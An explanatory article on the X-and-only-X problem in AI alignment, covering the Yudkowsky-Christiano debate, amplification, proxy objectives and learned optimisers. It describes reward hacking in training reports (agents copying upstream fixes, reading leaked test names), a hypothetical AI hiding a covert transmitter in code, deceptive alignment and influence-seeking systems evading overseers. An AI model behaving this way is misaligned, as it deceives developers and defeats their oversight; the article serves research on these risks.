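# The X-and-only-X problem: getting an AI system to do what was intended and nothing else

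## The problem as it was stated in 2018

The X-and-only-X problem is the difficulty of training an AI system to do a task X and nothing else that its developers would object to. Developers can often check that a system's output accomplishes X, and reward it for that. It is much harder to check that the output was optimised for X alone, and that it does not also do something else, Y, which they would reject if they understood it. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) raised the problem as one of several objections to a plan by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI.

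In his example, from the text on MIRI's blog, someone asks an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The result is easy to check by running the program on scrambled cubes and scoring it on how often it succeeds and how many steps it needs. Suppose the program also accesses the computer's memory in a rhythm that sends out mobile-phone signals. Currents in a memory chip give off faint radio waves, so software that controls the timing of memory accesses can in principle use the chip as a crude transmitter. The program still solves every cube in the same number of steps, so its score does not change.

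The user wanted a guarantee that, in Yudkowsky's words, "this was optimized for X and only X", with none of the many possible subtle bad Ys that a formula would struggle to detect in the finished output. Here X is solving the cube, and a Y is an unwanted extra, such as the phone signal. The checker is the test that produces the score.

Yudkowsky's claim is that one can write a simple loss function for X and cannot write one for "only X". A loss function is a formula that assigns a number to each output, with lower numbers for better ones. For the cube it might be

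L(p) = the average, over many scrambled cubes, of the steps that program p takes, counting 1,000 for each cube it fails to solve.

If p is any solver and p′ is the same solver with the transmitter added, then L(p) = L(p′), so a training process that uses only L has no basis for selecting p over p′. A developer who thinks of phone signals can put a radio receiver next to the machine and add a penalty to L for any signal detected, but this covers only one Y. The program might instead copy itself to another disk or leave a flaw for an attacker to use later, and somebody has to think of each possibility before adding a test for it. People can dispute whether "only X" describes what the program does or the process that produced it, but L doesn't measure "only X" in either sense.

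### How training rewards X

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. These are usually set by gradient descent. The training software works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over a great many examples. Developers don't write the resulting program by hand, and they can produce it without understanding how it works.

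In reinforcement learning the system acts, receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. A lecture on alignment at EPFL (2025), the technical university in Lausanne, sets out the version that developers apply to language models. In symbols, the aim is to find the parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

where x is a prompt, y is a completion that the model produces for it, R is the reward and E stands for the average. The lecture's method is gradient ascent, the same procedure as gradient descent but going uphill: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), with α as the size of the step. Everything the developers want has to enter through R. If R measures X, the formula has no term for Y at all, and optimisation pressure, the force with which training favours high-scoring outputs over others, acts on X only.

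Where R comes from depends on the task. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) distinguish three cases in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In Go, a short piece of code can determine who won. No such code exists for driving "well", but a person can judge the driving or demonstrate it. For designing a transit system or making economic policy, a single person can neither perform the task nor understand the agent's actions well enough to judge them. Waiting years to see how the economy fares would give feedback too slow to be of much use for training. In the last two cases, training depends on an overseer, meaning the person or AI system that evaluates another system's actions, and in the last case no unaided human can fill that role.

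Imitation is the main alternative to reward. Developers collect examples of what an expert did and train the system to match them, using a loss that measures how far its output is from the expert's in the same situation. A system trained this way has less room for surprising strategies than one that searches for whatever earns a high reward, but it is also unlikely to outperform the expert.

### Amplification and distillation

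Christiano's plan was meant to keep the relative safety of imitation without that ceiling. It alternates two steps. In amplification, a human H receives a question and several copies of the current agent A, breaks the question into smaller ones, gives these to the copies, and combines their answers into one. In distillation, the developers train a new agent to give the group's answer directly. The new agent then replaces A, and the two steps repeat.

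Christiano gives a small example of the first step, in which the agent does not know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The human asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together they have answered a question the agent could not answer alone, and distillation would train the next agent to answer it directly.

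At the start A answers at random, so the group is effectively just H, and the first trained agent learns to copy H's simplest answers. Suppose H works with two copies of A each time and every distillation succeeds perfectly. The first agent then stands in for one human, the second for a human plus two such agents (three humans), the third for seven, and the n-th for 2ⁿ − 1. After twenty rounds that is more than a million. Christiano and colleagues hope to end up with an agent that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. They add that the agent will generally not reproduce the team's division of labour internally. Training preserves the group's answers but not the steps that produced them.

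This last detail matters for the X-and-only-X problem because distillation is ordinary training with a checkable target. Here X is "gives the group's answers", and, as with the cube solver, the new agent might also be doing something else.

Christiano had already described a cycle of amplifying and retraining in October 2016. A year later DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained in a similar way, and Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, treated it as a working example of the same cycle. A neural network suggests moves, a slow search finds better ones by using the network many times to look ahead, and the network is then trained to predict what the search would have chosen. A reader commenting there thought that making this last step, distillation, safe was the hardest challenge in the whole approach. Yudkowsky objected to the analogy because Go has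 a clear external criterion, who wins, and every round can be checked against it. He argued that there is no such measure of improvement when amplifying human judgment on open-ended questions, so the method can get no further than the human's own thinking would eventually lead. Christiano accepted that amplification does no better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time, but he did not consider this a strong objection because he expected that humans with enough time would reach good enough answers.

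The first experiments came out in October 2018, five months after the exchange. Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, and working out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. According to OpenAI's plain-language account, these problems have known direct solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know. The agent learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked answers. But a hand-written algorithm played the part of the human throughout. The researchers say the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, and the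 experiments did not look for unwanted extras. They show that the loop can learn without an outside score when the work is known to be divisible. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) still listed the scheme, also known as iterated amplification, among the major contenders.

### The exchange

Yudkowsky summarised his objections to Christiano's approach on 16 March 2018. MIRI (2018) published the summary on 19 May, with Christiano's comments inserted at the points they answer. The text was "basically unedited", which explains some of its roughness. Yudkowsky warns that he may be criticising a straw version of the plan, and says he has not yet written up X-and-only-X properly but will try to summarise it. The few paragraphs that follow are the original statement of the problem. Christiano was also collecting criticism from others that spring. *Prize for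 probable problems* records $5,000 awarded for a post by Wei Dai, and the discussion around it, on how hard it is to learn corrigibility (roughly, a readiness to accept correction) in small pieces.

Much of the exchange concerns amplification rather than unintended additions to a system's behaviour. Yudkowsky's first point is that a system built from well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning itself. He uses John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who speaks no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole conducts a conversation in Chinese. Yudkowsky observes that this person has no way to express their own taste in restaurant orders. Similarly, a large bureaucracy of honest agents who each work for a day and see one fragment of the problem might carry out a computation that none of them understands, and their honesty would not affect the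 result. As a test case, he proposes agents that start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks, without blindly operating a bigger mind.

Christiano replied that he was not relying on good parts making a good whole. He thought systems act against their users' intentions because of specific optimisation pressures inside them. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. He granted that well-meaning agents can jointly carry out harmful optimisation, in which case "we're back to square one". He thought experiments on simple tasks should settle whether people can divide up hard intellectual work without this happening.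 A commenter on the post who was working on the question guessed that good demonstrations would arrive within one or two years. Asked about this two years later, the same commenter said that they had not arrived and that progress was reasonable but much slower than hoped.

The X-and-only-X problem comes up in the exchange in connection with imitation. Yudkowsky found the plan exciting mainly because an exact copy of a human would have only the properties the human already has, and so would avoid the problem. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would do this, but he thought it implausible and did not mean to depend on it. He also stated the problem a little differently. Reinforcement learning, as he uses the term, optimises the agent only for X. But this is liable to produce a Y-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues Y although the training rewarded only X. The system's actions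 are then optimised for both X and Y. This shifts attention from the finished program to the agent that wrote it, which would have included the phone signal on purpose.

Yudkowsky thought the problem would put careful developers at a disadvantage in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better. A team that cares less about safety can write a checker for X, connect it to the strongest optimisation method available, and let it run. A careful team can't do this because no checker for "only X" exists, so it has to solve new basic problems before it can trust what it has built. Yudkowsky did not consider the problem unsolvable. He placed it in a class of difficulties that together would "extremely plausibly" add two years to a safe project's development. He gave no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as an informed guess.

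Christiano proposed first to make a smarter agent the overseer of a weaker one, and to give it enough insight into the weaker agent's thinking to tell when an action has been optimised for the unwanted effect, Y. He called this informed oversight. He also proposed taking a given agent and finding the situations in which it is especially likely to produce bad outcomes, or else proving that it will not produce them, or understanding its internals well enough to see why it will not.

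## What "only X" can mean

A developer who asks for "only X" could mean three different things. On the *effects* reading, the output has no unwanted effects. On the *selection* reading, nothing but X shaped the output, so none of its features are there because they bring about something else. On the *aims* reading, the system that made the output has no aim but X. Yudkowsky's summary in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* mixes effects with selection. The phrase "not optimized for anything else on the side" is about how the program came about, while the absence of subtle bad Ys is about what the program contains.

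The difference matters because people check these things in different ways. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes "output-focused" verification, where people examine the output, from "process-focused" verification, where they examine what produced it. Running the cube solver, or listening for radio signals while it runs, is output-focused, while studying the system that wrote the solver is process-focused. The essay suggests that large parts of the alignment problem consist of coping with changes in how far people can rely on checking outputs.

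### Four test cases

Suppose a user asks an AI system for the cube solver and four things happen. Running the program warms the processor. The program has a memory leak, which means it fails by mistake to release some of the memory it uses, so the machine slows down during a long run. The system also deliberately put a phone signal in the program and hid it. Finally, while writing the program, the system corrected an unrelated mistake in the user's existing code, which the user had not asked for but is glad of.

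The table takes an unwanted effect to be one that the user would reject if they understood it.

| Case | Effects: nothing unwanted happens | Selection: only X shaped the output | Aims: the system aims only at X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the processor | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Accidental memory leak | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Deliberately hidden signal | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unrequested but welcome bug fix | Passes | Fails | Fails |

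Such a signal is physically possible. *GSMem* (Guri, Kachlon and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated transmissions on mobile-phone frequencies from a computer isolated from all networks.

The readings differ on the leak and the bug fix. The leak slows the user's machine, but it was not selected for that effect. The bug fix is there for a reason unrelated to solving cubes, though it does no harm. One commenter on the 2018 post distinguished malign plans disguised as benign ones from undetectable imperfections in general, and was not convinced that the imperfections called for great worry. On that view, the leak is an ordinary software fault and the signal is the danger. This seems right for a cube solver, but an accidental fault in a program that runs a power grid could still do a lot of damage.

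The readings also differ in other cases. Suppose the system hides a transmitter in the program but the computer's metal case blocks the signal. Nothing unwanted happens, yet the developer has good reason to distrust the next program. Or suppose the system aims only at X but copies code from a public library in which a stranger has hidden a transmitter. The system meets the aims reading, but its output fails the effects and selection readings. A system that would like to transmit but sees no use in it today might write a clean program. Christiano's plan to detect unwanted effects in a given action would find nothing wrong with that program, which is partly why he also wants to look for situations in which an agent is likely to behave badly.

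A system with no aim but X can also cause harm in pursuing it. If it aims only at the fewest steps, it might take over the user's other computers to search for shorter solutions. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in an interview that a commenter quotes under the post. He imagines asking only for two identical strawberries on a plate "without destroying the universe", and thinks achieving this is already 90% of the work, if not 99%.

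### Which effects count

A literal ban on every effect other than X would rule out every program. Any computation on an ordinary computer uses electricity, gives off heat, takes up machine time and changes what is in memory. It also emits faint radio waves, so their presence doesn't show that a program is doing more than X. A program that uses them to transmit a message differs in the pattern of the waves, which carries the message. Because a literal ban can't help a developer choose between programs, "only X" needs some standard for which effects count.

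The standard in the table is whether the user would reject an effect if they understood it, and that depends on the circumstances as well as the program. Heat that nobody minds in a desktop computer could spoil the readings of a sensitive instrument. The memory leak is harmless if the program runs for one second, since the operating system takes the memory back when the program ends, but it can crash a server that runs for months. The bug fix becomes unwelcome if another program relied on the old behaviour, or if the user had promised an auditor to leave the code alone. Developers therefore can't apply one list of forbidden effects everywhere, and researchers who propose formal measures of side effects have to account for the circumstances in the formula.

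The condition "if they understood it" is also demanding. A user who has never heard of radio emissions from memory chips will not object to the program as they see it. The standard depends on a judgment that the user has not made, and perhaps could not make about a program with millions of lines.

### Optimised for X, optimising for Y

Christiano's correction to Yudkowsky brings out an ambiguity in the selection reading, because reinforcement learning involves selection at two levels. The training process selects the agent's parameters, and the agent then selects its outputs. In the text that MIRI published, Christiano says that training selects the parameters for X alone, while an agent that optimises Y selects its outputs for both X and Y. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever spread humans' genes, but people, as Yudkowsky says in the interview, have "hundreds of different little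 goals" and no explicit goal of spreading genes.

A small model makes the point exact. Let S(p) be the score that program p earns for solving cubes, in whole points, and let T(p) be 1 if p transmits and 0 if it doesn't. Training rewards the agent with S(p). Suppose the agent has come to choose whichever program maximises

S(p) + 0.001 × T(p).

The Y-optimiser never gives up a point of score to send the signal, because the signal is worth only 0.001. But when several programs tie for the best score and some of them transmit, it picks one that does. Suppose one in a million of the tied programs transmits. An agent that considers only the score and breaks ties at random would earn the same reward as the Y-optimiser, but it would produce a transmitter about once in a million tasks, while the Y-optimiser would produce one every time.

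The model also helps explain why the leak and the signal deserve different reactions. Programmers often introduce memory leaks by accident, so finding one reveals little about the agent that wrote the program. A working transmitter is very unlikely to arise by accident, so a developer who managed to find one would learn a good deal about the agent.

If "shaped" in the selection reading refers only to the training criterion, this Y-optimiser passes, which makes the reading useless as a safety condition. "Shaped" must also cover the agent's own choices, which brings the selection reading close to the aims reading. Why training on X would produce an agent that aims at Y is a separate question about the training process.

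The aims reading is also difficult to apply, because developers do not write an agent's aims into a neural network and so have to infer them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, traces the main worry about misaligned systems to "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and that people may be unable to detect from the system's stated outputs. An agent could therefore pass every inspection of its outputs and still fail on this reading.

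However, "no aim but X" may be stricter than safety requires. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers the possibility that the reasonably safe behaviour of current systems in unfamiliar situations comes from "a complex tangle of strange alien drives". If it does, strange drives alone don't show that a system will behave badly. The essay grants that people find it harder to predict how less human-like motives will apply in a given case. So an agent might have several aims besides X and never cause trouble, but its developers would have little reason to be confident that it won't.

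### One test for X, and a claim about every Y

Passing the checker and being "only X" are claims of different logical form. A program passes if its score reaches some threshold c:

S(p) ≥ c.

Let U be the set of all extras that users would reject if they understood them. On the effects reading, the program is "only X" if

for every Y in U, p does not do Y.

One counterexample refutes this, but tests that find none prove it only if together they cover all of U. A guarantee about the agent, rather than a single program, must also hold in every situation the agent might meet.

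A developer can test X on a random sample of cases, even though "solves the cube" is also a claim about more cases than anyone can try. A standard cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ starting positions. If a program fails on 1% of them, the chance that it solves all of 500 random scrambles is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Nobody can sample U this way, because nobody has a list of its members to draw from. After a thousand negative tests for Ys that somebody has thought of, a developer still can't estimate how likely the others are.

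People can still sometimes establish a claim about every Y of a certain kind without listing them all. If a developer runs the solver on a separate machine that can only pass on a list of moves, the program can't copy itself to the user's disk, whatever code it contains. The developer reaches this conclusion by reasoning about what the setup makes impossible, and the reasoning can fail if an assumption is wrong. For example, a developer who forgot about radio waves would not have ruled out the phone signal.

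### Making X broader

If X covers too little, developers could try to include more in it. The 2018 comments contain two arguments for doing this, and each would make the word "only" unnecessary.

One commenter thought that the problem is real when the checker gives a pass or fail for a single task, but less serious when the reward comes from a model of everything people value. If such a model accurately predicted the value people would assign to any event, it would give the phone signal a negative score because people don't want it, and the AI system would work to avoid it. The commenter called this model "a huge ask", but saw it as a matter of getting much better at building accurate predictive models in complex domains, which researchers already do. It might not require solving any new basic problem.

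The model would help because it is broad. Its score would balance the heat against the program's usefulness, rise for the bug fix, and fall for the leak and the signal, without anyone having to list the possible Ys. If the model existed, it would also provide the missing standard for which effects count. Replacing pass-or-fail with a graded score would not help by itself, because the cube solver's loss was already graded and the signal left it unchanged.

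It is hard to keep the model accurate while a powerful search looks for outputs that it scores highly. Suppose there are a million candidate programs, each worth between 0 and 10 to its users. The model scores all of them correctly except for ten harmful ones, which it scores at 20. Its average error is tiny, and someone who tested it on a few hundred random programs would probably find no mistake. But a search for the highest score will pick one of those ten every time. Predictive models are usually judged accurate because they do well on typical cases, and optimisation pressure moves the system away from those cases towards whatever the model overrates. Improving average accuracy is therefore not enough, and this is where the commenter's comparison with existing work is weakest.

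If the model perfectly predicted what users would say about the program, the hidden signal would get no penalty, because users don't notice it. The model would have to predict what they would say if they took everything into account. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how to specify what people value, argues that for this reason even a perfect model of humans would not be enough. People can consider only small parts of the world when they compare options, but their "true values" would depend on all of it, and it is hard to specify what evaluating those values more precisely would mean.

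Christiano's distinction also applies to the broader X. Even if training optimised the agent for human values, using a flawless model of them as the reward, the agent might pursue something else that happened to agree with those values on the training cases.

The other argument requires much less than a model of all human values. Here X is "be a competent, catastrophe-free, corrigible act-based assistant". An act-based assistant chooses each action according to whether its overseer would approve. According to the comment containing this argument, people obviously wouldn't approve of a cube solver that sends phone signals, so the assistant "would just try really hard to not do that". The assistant would not need to know what a good future looks like. Its operators might have it develop whole brain emulation (running a person's mind as software), let the emulated people work on AI safety properly,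 and then shut the assistant down.

This argument depends mainly on approval. The commenter first wrote "corrigibility" instead, and changed it after another reader pointed out that the two ideas differ. The difference matters because a system that merely accepts correction could send the signal until somebody noticed and told it to stop.

The main reply, given in the same comment, is that most of the difficulty now lies in training an agent "to actually have property X, instead of just some approximation of X". During training, the overseer can reward only the actions that they approve of. An agent that avoids whatever the overseer would reject will receive the same rewards as one that avoids only what the overseer can detect, as long as the overseer keeps missing the same things. The original problem therefore recurs in training an agent to have X. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved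 technical alignment problem* treats getting an artificial general intelligence to be trying to do X as the technical alignment problem. It says that a plan to keep adjusting the reward function using feedback such as users' satisfaction won't work.

The assistant proposal is still more promising than the model of all values. The proposal's author thought it equally plausible that training for this X would be straightforward or that it would be really hard, though still much easier than instilling human values. Another reply in the thread compares the task to breeding an animal for docility, which is a simpler target than caring about one particular complex thing.

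A thought experiment in the comments, in which humans try their hardest to be safe assistants to an alien species, suggests that an approximation might be enough. One commenter at first doubted that the humans could learn enough of the aliens' ways to avoid every catastrophe. The commenter later became more favourable to the idea, because there don't seem to be many ways to cause an existential catastrophe and the humans could spot them about as well as the aliens could. This helps with extinction but does little for subtler Ys. The comment that proposed the assistant ends with one such case, in which an agent that has property X while more directly optimising for some Y might unintentionally manipulate its operators into serving that Y.

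## Why optimising for X produces extras

Training on X can produce an extra, Y, even though the checker for X doesn't reward Y for its own sake. Some extras raise the score, so a search for high scores finds them. Others are side effects of doing X that harm things the checker doesn't measure. Training for X might also produce a system with its own goal, which then does Y deliberately.

### Extras that raise the score

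Suppose a developer generates candidate programs at random, and 1% of them carry some Y. Scores among the clean programs follow a normal distribution. Programs with Y follow the same distribution, shifted up by one standard deviation. The developer keeps every program that scores more than c standard deviations above the clean average. If Q(c) is the chance that a clean program passes, the share of kept programs that carry Y is

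0.01 × Q(c − 1) ÷ [0.01 × Q(c − 1) + 0.99 × Q(c)].

| Cut-off c | Clean programs that pass | Share of kept programs that carry Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 1% |
| 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 16% |
| 4.26 | About 1 in 100,000 | 36% |
| 4.9 | About 1 in 2 million | 50% |

Although the developer never meant to reward Y, its share grows as the cut-off gets stricter because programs with Y are over-represented among the very best scores. The share depends heavily on how much Y helps. If Y adds a tenth of a standard deviation to the score instead of a whole one, only about 1.5% of the programs scoring above 4.26 have it. If Y lowers the score by one standard deviation, its share above 3.09 falls to about 0.02%.

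When Y has no effect on the score, its share stays at 1% whatever the cut-off. The phone signal in Yudkowsky's example is an extra of this kind, since the cube solver scores the same with or without it. Working transmitters must be extremely rare among randomly written programs, and selecting for good cube solving would leave them just as rare. The signal's lack of effect on the score explains why nothing removes it, but something else must cause it to appear.

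Gradient descent adjusts one network instead of discarding candidates, so these percentages don't apply to it. But it also strengthens whatever raises the score, including ways of scoring well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training Xiaomi's MiMo language models, gives examples from bug-fixing tasks in which the agent is rewarded if the tests pass. One agent installed a published release of the software to look for a more recent fix in its source code. A copied fix can pass every test without showing that the agent worked anything out from the bug report.

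Such openings are common in training environments, the sets of tasks, files and tests in which a system practises. *Avalon-M1* (2026), another report on reinforcement learning, reports that its team checked the environments before training and still merged 305 fixes across 114 of their code repositories during the run. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another kept the correct repair in the project's version history, where the agent could read it. Others had different faults, such as problems with no text. The team treated training as the real test of the environments, because that was when increasingly capable systems were trying to maximise the reward.

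The MiMo developers used a separate "hack agent" to search for leaks, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until it found no more. This removes the tricks that one agent can find. A more capable agent may find others, and selection would then favour those tricks because they raise the score, as Y does in the selection example.

The cube solver does X and adds something to it, whereas an agent that reward hacks by copying the repair only satisfies a checker that measures X badly. Better tests would help with the copying, but not with a harmless-looking extra that leaves the score unchanged.

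### Values the objective leaves out

An objective can also do damage through what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and acts through a robot. The person can give the robot only a proxy objective that covers J of these attributes, where J < L. The person's true utility U(s) rises with every attribute of the state s. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so once the world reaches this limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the state gradually and eventually maximises the proxy.

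The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The system might take the following path, with starting values chosen for illustration.

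| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in their own calculation for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

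A short theorem shows that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If this holds, then for any u, however low, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute drives true utility down to u or below, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the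 set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot could maximise while true utility keeps returning to at least u.

The recommendation example is too mild to show unlimited loss, because its budget counts squares. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the robot stops at zero. A case with two attributes shows the full effect. Let

U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), with s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0,

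and give the robot only s₁ to maximise. Utility is −2 at the starting point (0, 0), about −20 at (3, −3) and about −403 at (6, −6). Each further unit of s₁ is worth less than the last, and each unit taken from s₂ hurts more. If s₂ could not fall below −3, the damage would stop at about −20, which is why the theorem needs a low floor.

The result holds for any method of optimisation, but only if the robot keeps optimising. In the recommendation example, a robot that stopped part-way would have done its users good. The theorem also applies only when attributes compete for some resource. It covers the system from the previous section that takes over the user's other computers to search for shorter cube solutions, because that system uses something the user values to get more of X. It doesn't cover the phone signal, which brings the solver no extra points.

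Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the arrangement help, assuming that utility is concave and the resource constraint convex. One is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute exactly where it was. If the proxy matches true utility on the remaining attributes, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot hold a large and unknown set of things constant. Researchers who penalise side effects are trying to approximate this.

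The person can instead revise the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. By itself this guarantees nothing. In the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the person has a chance to react, so the safest policy is to switch it off at once. The proof of improvement needs a robot that wastes nothing, and so lowers an omitted attribute only to pay for something in the proxy. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time between checks. The person then puts into the proxy the J attributes with the highest sensitivity,

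(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly the utility gained for each unit of resource spent on attribute i. In the recommendation example this equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' choice of proxy is right at first. When all four attributes reach 5 their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop.

Combining the two ideas gives a stronger result. At each step the person has the robot trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and hold the rest constant. This process converges to the best possible state.

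These remedies suit an objective that is incomplete because the full list of attributes is too long to give the robot. They require the person to know which attributes matter most at each moment, so they help less with a Y that nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that regular revision also fails if the robot interferes with the person's ability to change the proxy. The proxy is their robot's only possible reason to interfere, but a trained system might have others.

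### Goals that training did not specify

A system can learn a goal that differs from the objective its developers used to train it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it is not an optimiser, though the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is an optimiser, but the network it produces need not be one. A network can learn to carry out its own search, however, and the paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits one level below the training process.

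They distinguish two problems this creates. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the developers intended. The leaky tests and the incomplete proxy are both failures of outer alignment. Inner alignment means matching the learned optimiser's own objective to the training objective, and it can fail even when the training objective is perfect.

Training might favour a network that searches because searching copes well with variety. Hubinger and colleagues sketch this with a toy model. Let P be the total optimisation power that training supplies, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining possibilities. There are N situations, and each needs a different strategy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching whenever it meets a situation, and spread the rest over the N situations in advance. Each situation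 then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in all. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With 5 situations, a network that does no searching gets 200 bits for each, and one that does 50 bits of searching gets only 150. With 100 situations the figures are 10 and 55, so the network that searches is far ahead. A search procedure can also be simpler to store. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than a list of every turn in one long maze, and training tends to prefer simpler networks.

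This explains why a learned optimiser might appear, but not why it would have the wrong goal. To explain that, they imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, so training can't distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may skilfully go to a red object instead of a door. The reward was correct in every training maze, and the error only shows in a new one.

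In the red-door case, the agent would fail visibly as soon as the colours changed. A learned optimiser that understood its training could be harder to catch, because it might pursue the training objective as a means to some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. In a related passage quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Christiano argues that once training searches over systems that understand the world well, any that seek influence will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. This is how the phone signal could get into the cube solver even though it earns no reward. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find such systems compared with ones that simply pursue the intended goal.

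Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that existing systems certainly did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and that nobody knew whether future systems would. They also expected it to be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser, because researchers understood little of how networks work and had no precise, general definition of an optimiser.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that training produces the wrong goals is that natural selection never gave humans the goal of spreading their genes. He therefore expects that optimising a complicated system for X hard enough to make it generally intelligent will produce a system with no explicit goal of doing X. He thinks this applies to any way of producing general intelligence that resembles current methods. A program that learns to play Go does just play Go, but he thinks this is only because it has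 no general model of the world and never has to act in new surroundings.

Hubinger and colleagues use the same comparison and suggest that people who decide not to have children may be acting against evolution's "objective". They call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Human evolution shows that strong selection for one thing can produce an intelligent creature that wants other things. But it is a single case, so we can infer little from it about how often this happens or how hard it is to prevent.

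In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano replied that nobody was steering evolution, and that it resembles training a system with no effort to stop it from failing badly in new situations. Even with the methods of 2018, he argued, a developer who wanted an AI system to care about X would train it in situations where X and other possible goals call for different behaviour, and in situations where nobody appears to be watching. In the maze example, this means adding blue doors and red objects that are not doors. A participant in the discussion agreed that this weakens the analogy with evolution. Developers would still have to think of colour in the first place, which is again the difficulty of listing possible Ys.

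His next reply was that the overseer need not be much less capable than the system in training, because before developers have an extremely intelligent system they will have a slightly less intelligent one that can guide the training. He thought Yudkowsky's side tended to assume a huge gap between the two, which he found unreasonable even if amplification failed. But *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* also quotes him as writing that attempts to suppress influence-seeking depend on knowing more than the system that seeks influence, which can avoid detection once it can outthink its overseers. A commenter on that essay hopes developers can avoid reaching this point by solving the problem for one small increase in intelligence at a time and using each generation to design the next. The commenter adds that this requires very low rates of failure, because a single random failure could turn into an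 adversary.

Christiano's third reply was the previous section's comparison with breeding an animal for docility, which is an easier target than a precise goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed a race of docile superhumans using basic methods. Nobody has tried this, so his reply rests on intuition about breeding, just as Yudkowsky's argument rests on a single evolutionary history.

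### Whether anything pushes towards misalignment

These replies rest on Christiano's view, described in the first section, that systems act against their users' wishes because of specific optimisation pressures. If he is right, developers can look for those pressures and keep them out. A critic in the comments angrily disagreed, writing "There is optimization pressure to be unaligned; of course there is!" and citing ordinary conflicts between employers and employees as evidence. The critic considered it self-delusion to claim to have removed the pressure.

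Christiano answered that removing the optimization pressure to be unaligned was his goal, and that he had never claimed to have done it. The critic was responding to a newsletter's summary, which said that "there is no optimization pressure to be unaligned" where Christiano had described what he hoped to build. He also argued that the critic's example, human employees, is a poor guide to a carefully built system, because employees come with a huge amount of pressure towards interests of their own, from their evolutionary history and all of their thinking.

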